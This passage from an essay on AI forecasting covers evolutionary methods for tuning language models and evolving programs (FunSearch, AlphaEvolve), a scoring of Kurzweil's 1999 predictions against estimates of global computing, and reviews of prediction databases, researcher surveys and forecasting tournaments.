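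Fewer than 30 copies can also be enough. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, got improvements with two copies after changing how the program adjusts the scores. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, two copies often tie, and a tie gives no information. *Hyper-ES* (2026), by contrast, argues that a small population will miss the useful directions in such an enormous space and slowly drift away from the original model. It therefore restricts the search to a few directions already known to reduce the error.

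*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) offers the simplest explanation of why tuning works, which is that good versions of a model are common near large trained models and very rare near small or untrained ones. Gan and Isola made 5,000 randomly changed versions of a trained language model, kept the 50 best, and combined their answers by vote. With the same amount of computation for training, this matched or beat GRPO and evolution strategies in most of their tests, though each later answer takes 50 times as much computation because it uses 50 models. Some of the gain came from better formatting of answers rather than better reasoning. If random guessing also works, evolution strategies succeed more because of the trained model than because of evolution.

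#### Training from scratch

Starting from random weights is a harder test. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, made very large populations practical with a method called EGGROLL. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an ordinary evolution strategy draws 16.8 million random numbers for each copy of the network. EGGROLL draws only 8,192, in two lists of 4,096, and fills the block by multiplying each number in one list by each number in the other. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, calculated that in a simple case this shortcut adds less than 0.1% to the sampling error for a block of that size.

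Sarkar and colleagues used a population of 1,048,576 to train a small language model that predicted text slightly better than a network trained by backpropagation (3.40 bits per character-sized unit of text, compared with 3.58). But the training took about 180 times as many hours on graphics processors. The backpropagation network was also of a different kind, and was trained with plain gradient descent instead of the more refined versions that developers normally use. The result is still impressive, because the evolved model used only whole numbers, which makes backpropagation difficult. It doesn't suggest that training an ordinary language model this way would save money.

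EGGROLL did better at tuning, raising a 14-billion-weight model's score on a difficult mathematics contest from 13% to 30% in 12 hours on 32 graphics processors. Kaya and Hashemi later halved the number of runs it needs for each random direction and reported gains in 11 of 14 tests. Evolution strategies need much less memory than backpropagation, so they may find a lasting use where memory is limited. In 2026, GRPO and similar methods were still the mainstream.

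### Programs that language models propose

The best-known successes of evolutionary search in this period evolved short computer programs instead of weights. Google DeepMind published the first of these systems, FunSearch, in December 2023, and a more general one, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. A person supplies a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores any candidate. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop that follows:

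1. The system picks some earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model reads the prompt and writes a change to the code.
3. The system compiles the new program, and the evaluator runs and scores it.
4. Correct programs with high scores go into the database, and the loop starts again.

To stop the whole population from becoming copies of one good program, the system may keep several separate populations, or keep the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one.

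FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets, which are sets of grid points with no three on a line. The goal is to find the largest such set. In eight dimensions with three positions in each, the grid has 6,561 points. FunSearch evolved a function that gives each point a priority, and a fixed program then added points in that order, skipping any that would complete a line. The largest set previously known had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

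AlphaEvolve works on much longer programs. *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) describes an advance from single short functions to whole codebases, but *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) says AlphaEvolve could not analyse code across several files. AlphaEvolve's developers tried it on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

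| System | Problem | Previous best | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | largest cap set in eight dimensions | 496 points | 512 points |
| AlphaEvolve | multiplications needed for two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers | 49 | 48 |
| AlphaEvolve | equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |

The saving of one multiplication in 49 grows when a program splits a large matrix into blocks and applies the method again at each level. For matrices of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, which have six levels, it reaches about 12%. Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own systems. A scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found recovered 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and a faster piece of code cut the training time of a Gemini model by 1%.

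Other groups soon built open versions, including OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and the system in *CodeEvolve* (2025). *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) builds on OpenEvolve to improve bounds for another old problem, finding the largest number of ones a grid of zeros and ones can hold without containing a forbidden pattern.

These systems still need a problem whose answers are easy to score, as the planners at Deere did. They can also waste a lot of effort. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, warns that a run can get stuck in a loop where lucky variations raise the score slightly without real progress.

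### Were the forecasts for genetic algorithms right after all?

Much like Koza's genetic programming, AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, scores them and breeds new ones from the best. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes it as essentially an evolutionary system. The 512-point cap set would easily meet Koza's criteria for a human-competitive result.

Koza's method and AlphaEvolve differ in how they produce new programs. Koza's programs varied by random changes and swaps, and a random change to working code usually breaks it. AlphaEvolve's changes come from a neural network trained by backpropagation on an enormous amount of human writing and code. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) calls language models "mutation operators" with knowledge of the field, which is accurate but understates their role. FunSearch, which used relatively small language models,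 needed millions of proposals for a problem, while AlphaEvolve's developers report that thousands were enough with stronger models.

Evolution does contribute to AlphaEvolve's results, which were worse when its developers switched off the evolutionary loop and repeatedly asked the language model to improve the starting program. Results were also worse when they used only a small language model. Neither test shows how well the loop would work with random mutations instead of a language model, but the record of genetic programming before 2012 gives some indication.

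Some newer systems rely less on evolution. *AgentDiscover* (2026) criticises AlphaEvolve for confining the language model to proposing candidates inside a loop that people designed. Its own system lets agents look through past attempts and decide which to build on. The paper also describes another system, Meta-Harness, that has no selection rule. If this approach becomes standard, the search will resemble a researcher reviewing earlier work more than it resembles natural selection.

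Goldberg's forecast probably held up best. A language model trained on text from many fields can carry ideas between them, as he intended his "creative" algorithms to do, but he expected to get those by improving genetic algorithms. Koza correctly predicted that evolved programs would produce increasingly impressive results, but he expected them to need very little human input, which was wrong. The huge populations and crossover that Holland put his hopes in have little to do with these successes, although a language model given several earlier programs at once can combine them.

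### Where evolutionary search stood at the end of 2026

Evolutionary search has hardly moved on the five measures since 2011. It has clearly reached only first commercial use. Routine use in factory scheduling is still probable, but no one has counted it, and evolutionary search has not reached the other three measures. Of these, it comes closest to mass use inside products. Anyone who uses Google's services now benefits from a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve found, though the rule, like NASA's antenna, is a finished product of a search that doesn't run during use. Nothing suggests that a large share of people or firms deliberately use evolutionary search. Systems like AlphaEvolve need a language model for every new candidate, so their growth also adds to neural networks' share of computing.

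De Garis forecast an evolved brain of a billion neurons for 2001. None existed by 2026, so his forecast was at least 25 years too early. Sarkar and colleagues used evolutionary search to tune a network with 14 billion weights, but the network had already gained nearly all its abilities through backpropagation. Uber evolved networks from random weights, but they had about 4 million weights and far fewer neurons.

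## Kurzweil's 1999 forecasts for 2009 and 2019, scored

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (1999) predicted that by 2019 neural networks and genetic algorithms would together take up most of the world's computing. This was bolder than any of the market forecasts, which predicted sales of one or two billion dollars. He wrote the book in 1998 and described 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in the present tense. By the most natural count, he was probably only two or three years early about neural networks, but he was completely wrong about genetic algorithms.

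### What Kurzweil predicted

For 2009, Kurzweil expected "increasing interest" in massively parallel neural networks, genetic algorithms and other forms of what he called "chaotic" or complexity theory computing. (Massively parallel systems do a very large number of calculations at once.) He expected most computation to still be sequential, one step after another, with limited parallel processing.

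For 2019, he wrote that the majority of computers' "computes" would be "devoted to massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms". He didn't define a compute but seems to have meant a single calculation. He also expected the two methods to merge. In his account, human genes start a rapid process in which the brain's connections form and then compete to survive, rather than specifying the exact wiring. He predicted that by 2019 the standard way of wiring an artificial network would use a similar genetic algorithm.

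Kurzweil thought an intelligent machine needed the right formulas, some knowledge and a lot of computation. He believed all the useful formulas were variations on three themes: searching through possible moves and replies, as a chess program does; networks that organise themselves; and evolution. Networks and evolution could acquire most of their knowledge by learning, so they mainly lacked computation, which was getting cheaper every year.

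### The argument from hardware

Kurzweil started by estimating the brain's speed. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by about 1,000 connections each and an assumed 200 calculations per second per connection, which gave 20 million billion calculations per second. This was twice the figure that DARPA's panels had used in 1988. Kurzweil considered his estimate high and noted that others were 10 to 1,000 times lower.

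In 1997, $2,000 worth of neural chips could process about 2 billion connections per second. Kurzweil argued that engineers could double both the number of processors and their speed every two years. Neural networks benefit fully from both because their units can all work at once. Their speed would therefore quadruple every two years, or double every year. Twenty-three doublings between 1997 and 2020 would bring 2 billion connections per second to about 17 million billion, close to his figure for the brain.

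The same reasoning gave 2025 for an ordinary personal computer, since general-purpose calculations cost more than the simple, repetitive ones in a neural network. Kurzweil thought 2020 was the better estimate because he expected most computations by then to be "of the neural-connection type".

Kurzweil's forecast about neural networks' share of computing was an assumption behind his hardware forecast, and the hardware trend did not support it. He had data on the price of computation since the early 20th century, but he gave no data here on what people used computers for. A reader in 1999 could have accepted all his hardware figures and still expected people to use the extra speed for games and video.

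The hardware fell behind his schedule anyway. Kurzweil expected a $4,000 device (in 1999 dollars) to match the brain in 2019. That agrees with his other figures, since $4,000 in 2019 should buy as much speed as $2,000 a year later. But by Dan Hammerstrom's figure, a graphics processor of 2020 handled about 5 trillion connections per second, so reaching 20 million billion would have taken 4,000 of them. Chips designed for neural networks were perhaps ten times as fast, and 400 of those still cost far more than $4,000.

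### Moravec's version

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, reached a similar date in 1998 without counting connections. He compared robot vision programs with the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. Both detect edges and movement. A program needed about 100 instructions for each detection. The retina makes about a million detections ten times a second, so a computer would need a billion instructions per second to match it. The whole brain is very roughly 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 100 trillion instructions per second. Moravec expected cheap machines to reach this speed in the 2020s.

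Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing speed is 200 times lower than Kurzweil's, but if computer speed doubles every year, that difference changes the forecast date by less than eight years. When growth is fast, the date is less sensitive to the brain estimate than to the growth rate, which Kurzweil got wrong.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up better. By 2025, a high-end gaming graphics card could perform about 100 trillion operations per second, though these are not quite the same as the instructions Moravec counted. He also assumed less, because his argument didn't depend on neural networks. It required only that programs for other tasks could be about as efficient as robot vision programs, which is a different but still large assumption.

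### How Kurzweil graded himself

In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil graded 147 of his forecasts for 2009. He marked 115 as correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong. Adding the first two groups gave him a score of 86%.

Kurzweil graded a forecast "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or two. One such forecast was that supercomputers would match his figure for the brain's speed in 2009. When he graded it, the fastest machine in the world ran at about an eighth of that speed, and IBM was building one that would reach it in 2012. He argued that he had made his forecasts by decade, and that his critics had expected him to be wrong by decades or centuries. This argument has some merit when a supercomputer arrives three years late, but a forecaster who allows himself extra time should say how much before he knows the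 results.

Some of the forecasts he marked as fully correct are more doubtful. For example, he had predicted that people would commonly have computers embedded in their clothing and jewellery. His evidence included music players clipped to sleeves and a range of jackets, vests and trousers with up to 24 hidden pockets for gadgets.

Kurzweil also marked the forecast about neural networks and genetic algorithms as correct, but he mentioned neither in his explanation. He wrote that most advanced pattern recognition systems used algorithms based on chaos or complexity theory, and gave Wolfram Alpha as a recent example. Wolfram Alpha, a website launched in May 2009, computes answers to factual questions from structured data, so it is a poor example of a system that learns. His other evidence was that business computers had processors with two or four cores but still got most of their power from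 fast serial computation. This supports only the part of the forecast that predicted little change.

The other part, about increasing interest, is doubtful for 2009. Neural networks were still out of favour in research, and interest did not grow widely until after 2012. For genetic algorithms, the annual competition for human-competitive results had fewer winners in 2009 than in 2004 or 2005, which is weak evidence about general interest but does not suggest an increase.

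Even the part about sequential processing is less certain than it seems. In the same document, Kurzweil gave the PlayStation 3 console a speed of 2 trillion operations per second, most of it for graphics, and put sales at 33.5 million. Together those consoles could nominally perform 67 million trillion operations per second. A billion PCs with two cores, each performing 2 billion operations per second one after another, would manage only 4 million trillion. The console speed is a manufacturer's peak figure, but a large gap would remain even if it were corrected sharply downward. Although most programs in 2009 were sequential, most of the operations that computers could perform were probably parallel graphics calculations.

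Kurzweil was hardly a neutral judge of this. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his ventures relied on the credibility of his vision. One, Singularity University, which he co-founded, charged $15,000 for nine days of executive training.

### What volunteers made of the forecasts

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI forecasting, was dissatisfied with the gradings he found online and organised his own. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he began by grading ten randomly chosen forecasts for 2009 himself. He judged five true to some extent and four false, and couldn't classify the last. A reader who graded the same sample judged only 10% to 20% of it true. The reader required every part of a forecast to be right, whereas Armstrong gave some credit if most of it was.

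Armstrong then recruited volunteers from two online forums. A companion post, also titled *Assessing Kurzweil*, explains the method. Armstrong split Kurzweil's chapter into 172 statements and gave each volunteer a list in random order. Eighteen people signed up, and nine delivered a total of 531 judgements. One volunteer graded all 172 statements, and another graded only ten. The volunteers graded each statement as true, weakly true, cannot decide, weakly false or false.

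The instructions allowed Kurzweil until 2011 for his forecasts to come true. A forecast had to be something a person in 1999 could have understood and profited from. Volunteers were not to give ambiguous statements the benefit of the doubt, or to mark a statement down for being trivial. A separate group on Youtopia, a website for volunteers, graded all but one of the same statements, but its members could choose which ones to grade.

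In 2020 another 34 volunteers graded the forecasts for 2019, split into 105 statements. Twenty-four of them graded every statement, and all 34 together made 3,078 judgements. The volunteers ignored the effects of the pandemic, which would have made some forecasts about remote meetings and teaching look much better a year later.

| Grading | Forecasts for | Statements | True or mostly true | False or mostly false |
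|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 57% |
| Volunteers in 2020 | 2019 | 105 | about 24% | about 65% |

Kurzweil called the remaining 12% of his forecasts partially correct. In the other gradings, the remaining judgements were "cannot decide". About half of all the judgements in 2020 were "false", the harshest grade. The volunteers agreed unanimously on five statements about virtual reality or lifelike communication at a distance, and judged all five to be false.

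Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster with "very poor self-assessment". He thought even a 30% score was much better than chance, but admitted this was only an impression, since nobody knows how many such forecasts would come true by luck. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) later included Kurzweil's book as one of its five case studies.

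### Why the scores differ so much

Readers of Armstrong's results suggested several reasons for the gap between 86% and 42%, besides Kurzweil grading himself generously. One is how graders divide the text. If four statements depend on one invention that never appears, a grader who separates them counts four failures, while one who keeps them together counts one.

Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also raise the forecaster's score. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, then wondered whether the second deserved any credit. The 2009 forecast about neural networks similarly claims that interest would grow but that most computing would stay as it was. A grader who scored these claims separately could give half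 credit for the second alone, even though it predicts no change.

Vague words also make the forecasts hard to score. "Increasing interest" could describe a few more papers or a boom. One reader thought Kurzweil called things "common" once they were on sale, whereas the reader used the word for things nobody would be surprised to see. The instruction to give no benefit of the doubt settled such cases against Kurzweil. That is fair if the purpose is to find out whether his forecasts were useful, but it produces a lower score than grading by what he probably meant.

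The volunteers may also not have known how far some technologies had spread, and most such mistakes would count against a forecast. The 2020 instructions asked them for an intuitive judgement when the wording was ambiguous. Intuition is a reasonable guide to whether people routinely wear displays in their contact lenses, but it is nearly useless for judging whether most computation goes to neural networks. That requires an estimate, because nobody can see what the world's computers are calculating.

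### How much of the world's computing goes to neural networks

Figures for training computation show that the forecast was ambitious for 2019. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3, one of the largest networks of 2020, took about 310 billion trillion operations. The PlayStation 3 consoles Sony had sold by 2010 could nominally have performed that many in 77 minutes. Training Grok 4, released in 2025, would have taken them about 86 days.

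Neural networks use computation in training and also every time they translate a sentence or rank a video, so an estimate of the total has to start from the number of machines and their average speed. The table below uses round assumptions for both, and any of them could be wrong by a factor of two or three. Capacity is in billions of trillions of operations per second. AI chips are data-centre processors that run mainly neural networks.

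| Machines | Capacity, end of 2019 | Capacity, end of 2025 | Part of capacity in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and ordinary PCs | 5 billion × 200 billion = 1 | 6 billion × 1 trillion = 6 | 1% |
| Consoles and gaming PCs | 200 million × 5 trillion = 1 | 300 million × 10 trillion = 3 | 8% |
| Ordinary servers | 50 million × 2 trillion = 0.1 | 80 million × 5 trillion = 0.4 | 20% |
| AI chips | 1 million × 100 trillion = 0.1 | 15 million × 1,000 trillion = 15 | 30% |

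AI chips therefore accounted for 0.1 of the total 2.2 in 2019, or about 5% of capacity. By the end of 2025 they accounted for 15 of 24.4, or 61%. If their share grew at a steady rate in between, it passed half in early 2025.

However, capacity is a poor match for Kurzweil's wording, because an idle phone's capacity isn't devoted to anything. The last column of the table therefore adjusts for use. Kurzweil remarked that typing text used less than 1% of a notebook computer's capacity, and the table applies 1% to all phones and ordinary PCs. It applies 8% to gaming machines, which corresponds to two hours of play a day. Owners of AI chips keep them much busier because the chips are expensive.

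Multiplying capacity by use gives 0.03 for AI chips in 2019, out of a total of 0.14, or 21%. More than half of the operations that year went to video games. In 2025, AI chips account for 4.5 out of 4.88, or 92%. On this measure, neural networks gained a majority around the end of 2021.

A third way to measure AI chips' share of computing is by electricity use. In 2019, a million AI chips at half a kilowatt each, including cooling, used about half a gigawatt. In 2025, fifteen million at one kilowatt each used 15 gigawatts. If all other computers and data centres used about 60 gigawatts in both years, AI chips' share rose from about 1% to 20%. This share is much smaller than their share of operations because they perform far more operations per unit of electricity than other machines do.

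| What is counted | Neural networks' share, 2019 | Share, 2025 | Majority reached | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 5% | 61% | about 2025 | about +6 |
| Operations performed | 21% | 92% | 2021 or 2022 | +2 or +3 |
| Electricity | 1% | 20% | not by the end of 2025 | more than +6 |

The number of AI chips in 2019 is one of the least certain inputs. If there were three times as many as the table assumes, they performed 45% of operations that year, and if there were a third as many, 8%. Kurzweil's forecast fails in both cases, though only narrowly in the first. The same errors in the 2025 figure would put the chips' share of operations between 80% and 97%, so it is fairly certain that they performed most operations that year. Their share of capacity would be between 35% and 83%, so they may not have held a majority of it.

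Two choices in the estimate matter more than these errors. AI chips are fastest with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which are precise enough for neural networks. Games and scientific programs generally use 32 bits. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is about 15 times slower at ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. If every machine were rated by its speed at that arithmetic, AI chips would have had only about a tenth of the world's capacity in 2025. This would be an odd way to count, because almost nobody runs neural networks that way, but it shows that a count of operations means little unless the precision is also given.

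The estimate also leaves out Bitcoin mining. At the end of 2019, mining machines made about 100 billion billion guesses per second at a numerical puzzle, and each guess takes several thousand simple operations. That was thousands of times as many operations as everything in the table combined, and in 2025 the machines still performed hundreds of times as many. Leaving them out is reasonable because a mining chip repeats one fixed calculation and can't run any other program, so it is hardly a computer in Kurzweil's sense. But if mining is included, neural networks have never come close to performing a majority of operations.

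Kurzweil's "computes" seems closest in meaning to operations performed by programmable computers, and on that reading his date was two or three years too early. Some readers of the 2020 grading suspected that his forecasts for 2019 would come true, but not until 2029 or even 2039. That was too pessimistic for his forecast of neural networks' share of computing.

Kurzweil was nearly right, although his hardware argument was flawed. He expected neural networks to run on cheap personal devices as powerful as a brain, because the calculations would cost so little. Computing power per dollar grew more slowly than he had assumed, but companies made up for it by buying millions of expensive chips for data centres. As a result, neural networks came to perform most of the world's computing operations while most firms still reported no use of AI.

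### The two methods scored separately

Kurzweil's forecast for 2019 is true if the combined share of neural networks and genetic algorithms exceeds half. Neural networks could therefore make it true by themselves, and in practice they accounted for nearly all of that share. Evolutionary search used too little computing in 2019 or 2025 to affect any of the percentages above. Even 15,000 AI chips running only evolutionary search throughout 2025 would have made up 0.1% of the total. The experiments with evolution strategies described earlier typically used a few dozen chips for some hours.

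| Forecast | Neural networks | Genetic algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing interest by 2009 | about 2012, error +3 | no clear increase |
| Majority of computation by 2019 | 2021 or 2022, error +2 or +3 | not reached, error more than +7 |
| Evolution as the standard way of wiring networks by 2019 | not reached, error more than +7 | not reached, error more than +7 |

Systems like AlphaEvolve make genetic algorithms slightly harder to score, because a generous grader could count all of these systems' computation toward both neural networks and genetic algorithms. But the language model does most of that computation, and these systems are a small part of what AI chips run.

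The forecast about wiring failed because people still design the layouts of nearly all important networks, and backpropagation sets the weights. Kurzweil based the forecast on an analogy with the brain, where he thought an evolutionary process selected the connections. That may be a fair description of how brains develop, but it was no reason to expect evolution to be the most efficient way to wire an artificial network, and backpropagation was already much more efficient when he wrote.

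One reader who returned to Armstrong's post in 2020 thought Kurzweil had generally done better on software than on hardware and biology. The reader acknowledged the mistake about genetic algorithms but argued that most people in 1999 would have dismissed the idea that massively parallel neural networks would be widely used 20 years later. Vapnik's losing bet against neural networks supports this. Kurzweil made his forecast while support vector machines were replacing neural networks in research, and he predicted the future of neural networks better than many specialists did.

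## What the record says about AI timeline forecasts

The forecasts of the 1980s and 1990s were roughly right about neural networks and badly wrong about genetic algorithms. Two methods are too few to support a general rule about AI forecasts, but researchers have also studied lists of published predictions, surveyed thousands of AI specialists and run forecasting tournaments. Many of these forecasts are about human-level AI, which people define in different ways, so they are harder to score than sales forecasts.

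### Choosing the winner afterwards

Around 1990, companies and researchers were promoting at least four approaches to AI: expert systems, fuzzy logic, neural networks and genetic algorithms. Only neural networks went on to dominate the field, although at the time expert systems earned more and Market Intelligence Research expected fuzzy logic to grow faster.

Forecasts about neural networks generally named the right technology but dated it too early. This may not be true of AI forecasts in general, because anyone who picks neural networks as the example already knows that they succeeded. De Garis's evolved brain and the DARPA panels' belief that neural networks would have to rely on analog chips and optics do not seem to fit the pattern.

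A list written before the outcomes were known allows a fairer test. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Richard Albright reviewed the list in 2002 and found that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications had. He attributed the higher rate to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing. Forecasters may therefore name the right technology more often in computing than in other fields, though genetic algorithms belong to computing too.

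Armstrong and colleagues suggest also asking whether a forecast would still have come true if history had gone slightly differently. Moore's Law does well on this test, because chips would probably have kept improving in almost any world with a market economy. The date of neural networks' success does worse, because AlexNet might have come years later if video games had not created a mass market for graphics processors, or if Fei-Fei Li had listened to the mentor who thought ImageNet went too far. Kurzweil mentioned neither in his argument, so luck may partly explain why he was off by only two or three years.

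### Ninety-five dated predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 AI predictions that two researchers collected from publications since 1950. Ninety-five of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

Gaps of 50 years between predicted dates were common. The most common prediction, made in 34 of the 95 cases, was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Such a date is convenient for forecasters because it makes their work seem relevant but can't be proved wrong until late in their careers. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of those fell within five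 years of the forecaster's expected death, so the theory fit the data poorly.

Psychologists would expect experts to be bad at forecasting when human-level AI will arrive. Experts judge well when a task repeats and they soon learn whether they were right, but nobody has had such feedback on this question. American firms that forecast their own use of AI six months ahead had much better conditions, and their forecasts were accurate.

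Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reported that experts' predictions looked the same as non-experts', but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data did not record who was an expert. They had apparently misread a column about how each person reached a prediction, in which "expert authority" was one possible answer. As a result, five people, including Kurzweil and Moravec, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, accepted the correction. He argued that the main conclusion survived because experts still disagreed widely, many past predictions had failed, and the conditions for learning to predict AI were poor.

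Armstrong then recounted the predictions by group. The table combines his recount with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, which cover only predictions made since 2000. (AI Impacts is a research group that studies AI forecasts. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.)

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date |
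|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

AGI researchers were about as optimistic as futurists and much more optimistic than other AI researchers, though each group was small. The AGI researchers may have known more, or people who expect AGI soon may be more likely to work on it.

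Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 predictions had already failed and that these looked about as far ahead as the rest. They took this as a sign that forecasters were repeating old mistakes. But by 2012, a prediction made in 2000 could have failed only if it looked ahead 12 years or less, while one made in 1960 could have looked ahead up to 50. Failed predictions are therefore bound to have unusually short horizons. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that if their horizons nevertheless match those of the whole set, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

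Comparing forecasts made before and after 2000 gives Armstrong and Sotala better support. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a cleaned version of the data, reports that people in both periods predicted AI about equally far in the future. If forecasters in 1990 and 2010 both expect human-level AI in 20 years, at least one group must be wrong.

The field's reputation for early optimism comes largely from the few people who published predictions, and they were unusual. AI Impacts (2015) found that surveys give dates about a decade later than public statements do. A 1970s survey by the AI researcher Donald Michie suggests that most computer scientists did not expect human-level AI by 2014, and they were right.

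### Five famous predictions

In 2014, Armstrong and colleagues closely examined five well-known predictions. One was the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. Its forecast was wildly wrong, although its organisers were leading scientists with a definite plan and, by the standards of the time, it should have been the most reliable forecast available. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was an outsider who antagonised people in the field, but his criticism of it proved very perceptive.

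The other three cases were Kurzweil's 1999 book, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, and Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would develop dangerous drives. Armstrong and colleagues thought Omohundro's argument worked better as a warning of what could happen than as a claim about what must happen. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than unaided judgement. The five cases were chosen for their fame, so they can't show how often outsiders beat specialists. The neural network record has examples both ways, since Kurzweil did better than Vapnik but the market analysts were outsiders too.

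Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only work and money, which they called "grind", from progress that needs a new insight. People forecast grind reasonably well. Insights are harder to forecast, and mathematicians seldom try to predict when somebody will solve a famous problem. People who forecast from computer speed assume that only grind remains. For neural networks, that assumption was closer to the truth than most specialists thought, because AlexNet was much like a 1998 network with far more data and computation, though nobody could have known in 1998 that this would be enough.

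### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid relying on people who volunteer a prediction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports surveys of 738 researchers in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023, all of whom had recently published in leading AI venues. Some were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others answered a similar question about every occupation. Both groups were told to "think feasibility, not adoption". The table shows the years by which the combined answers put the chance at 50%, including those from a similar survey in 2016.

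| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for tasks moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two. But of 18 specific tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys.

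The answers also depend heavily on wording. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, yet the 2023 forecasts for the two were 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues could not fully explain this gap. They also asked half of the respondents when the chance would reach certain levels, and the other half how likely the event was by certain years. For tasks, the first group's answers put a 50% chance at 17 years and the second group's at 34. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift, but the shift was probably real, because even 34 years is less than the 37 in the combined 2022 forecast. Adamczewski (2024) adds in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must make several judgement calls when they fit curves to people's answers and combine them.

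In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. The forecast error is −28 years, about as large as de Garis's but in the opposite direction, and the researchers made the forecast less than two years before the solution was published.

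An expert panel did better in 2025. The most optimistic quarter of its members gave AI an 81% chance of solving such a problem, or substantially helping to, by 2040, while the most pessimistic quarter gave it 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted the speed of progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

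### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on precise questions and are scored once the answers are known. In 2022, 169 specialists and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records of predicting world events, took part in a large tournament. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probabilities each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

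| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

How bad these forecasts were depends on whether the four results count as separate surprises. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would put the chance of all four happening at only about 1 in 32,000. But all four depended on the same rapid improvement in language models. If the other three were certain to happen whenever AI reached gold level, the chance was 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. The actual chance is between these two figures. The results are closer to one surprise than to four, but they are still strong evidence that people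 underestimated AI in those years.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Capturing carbon requires companies to build and pay for a lot of equipment, while a gold-level result requires one system to succeed once. This may explain why the errors went in opposite directions, though a handful of questions is too few to establish it.

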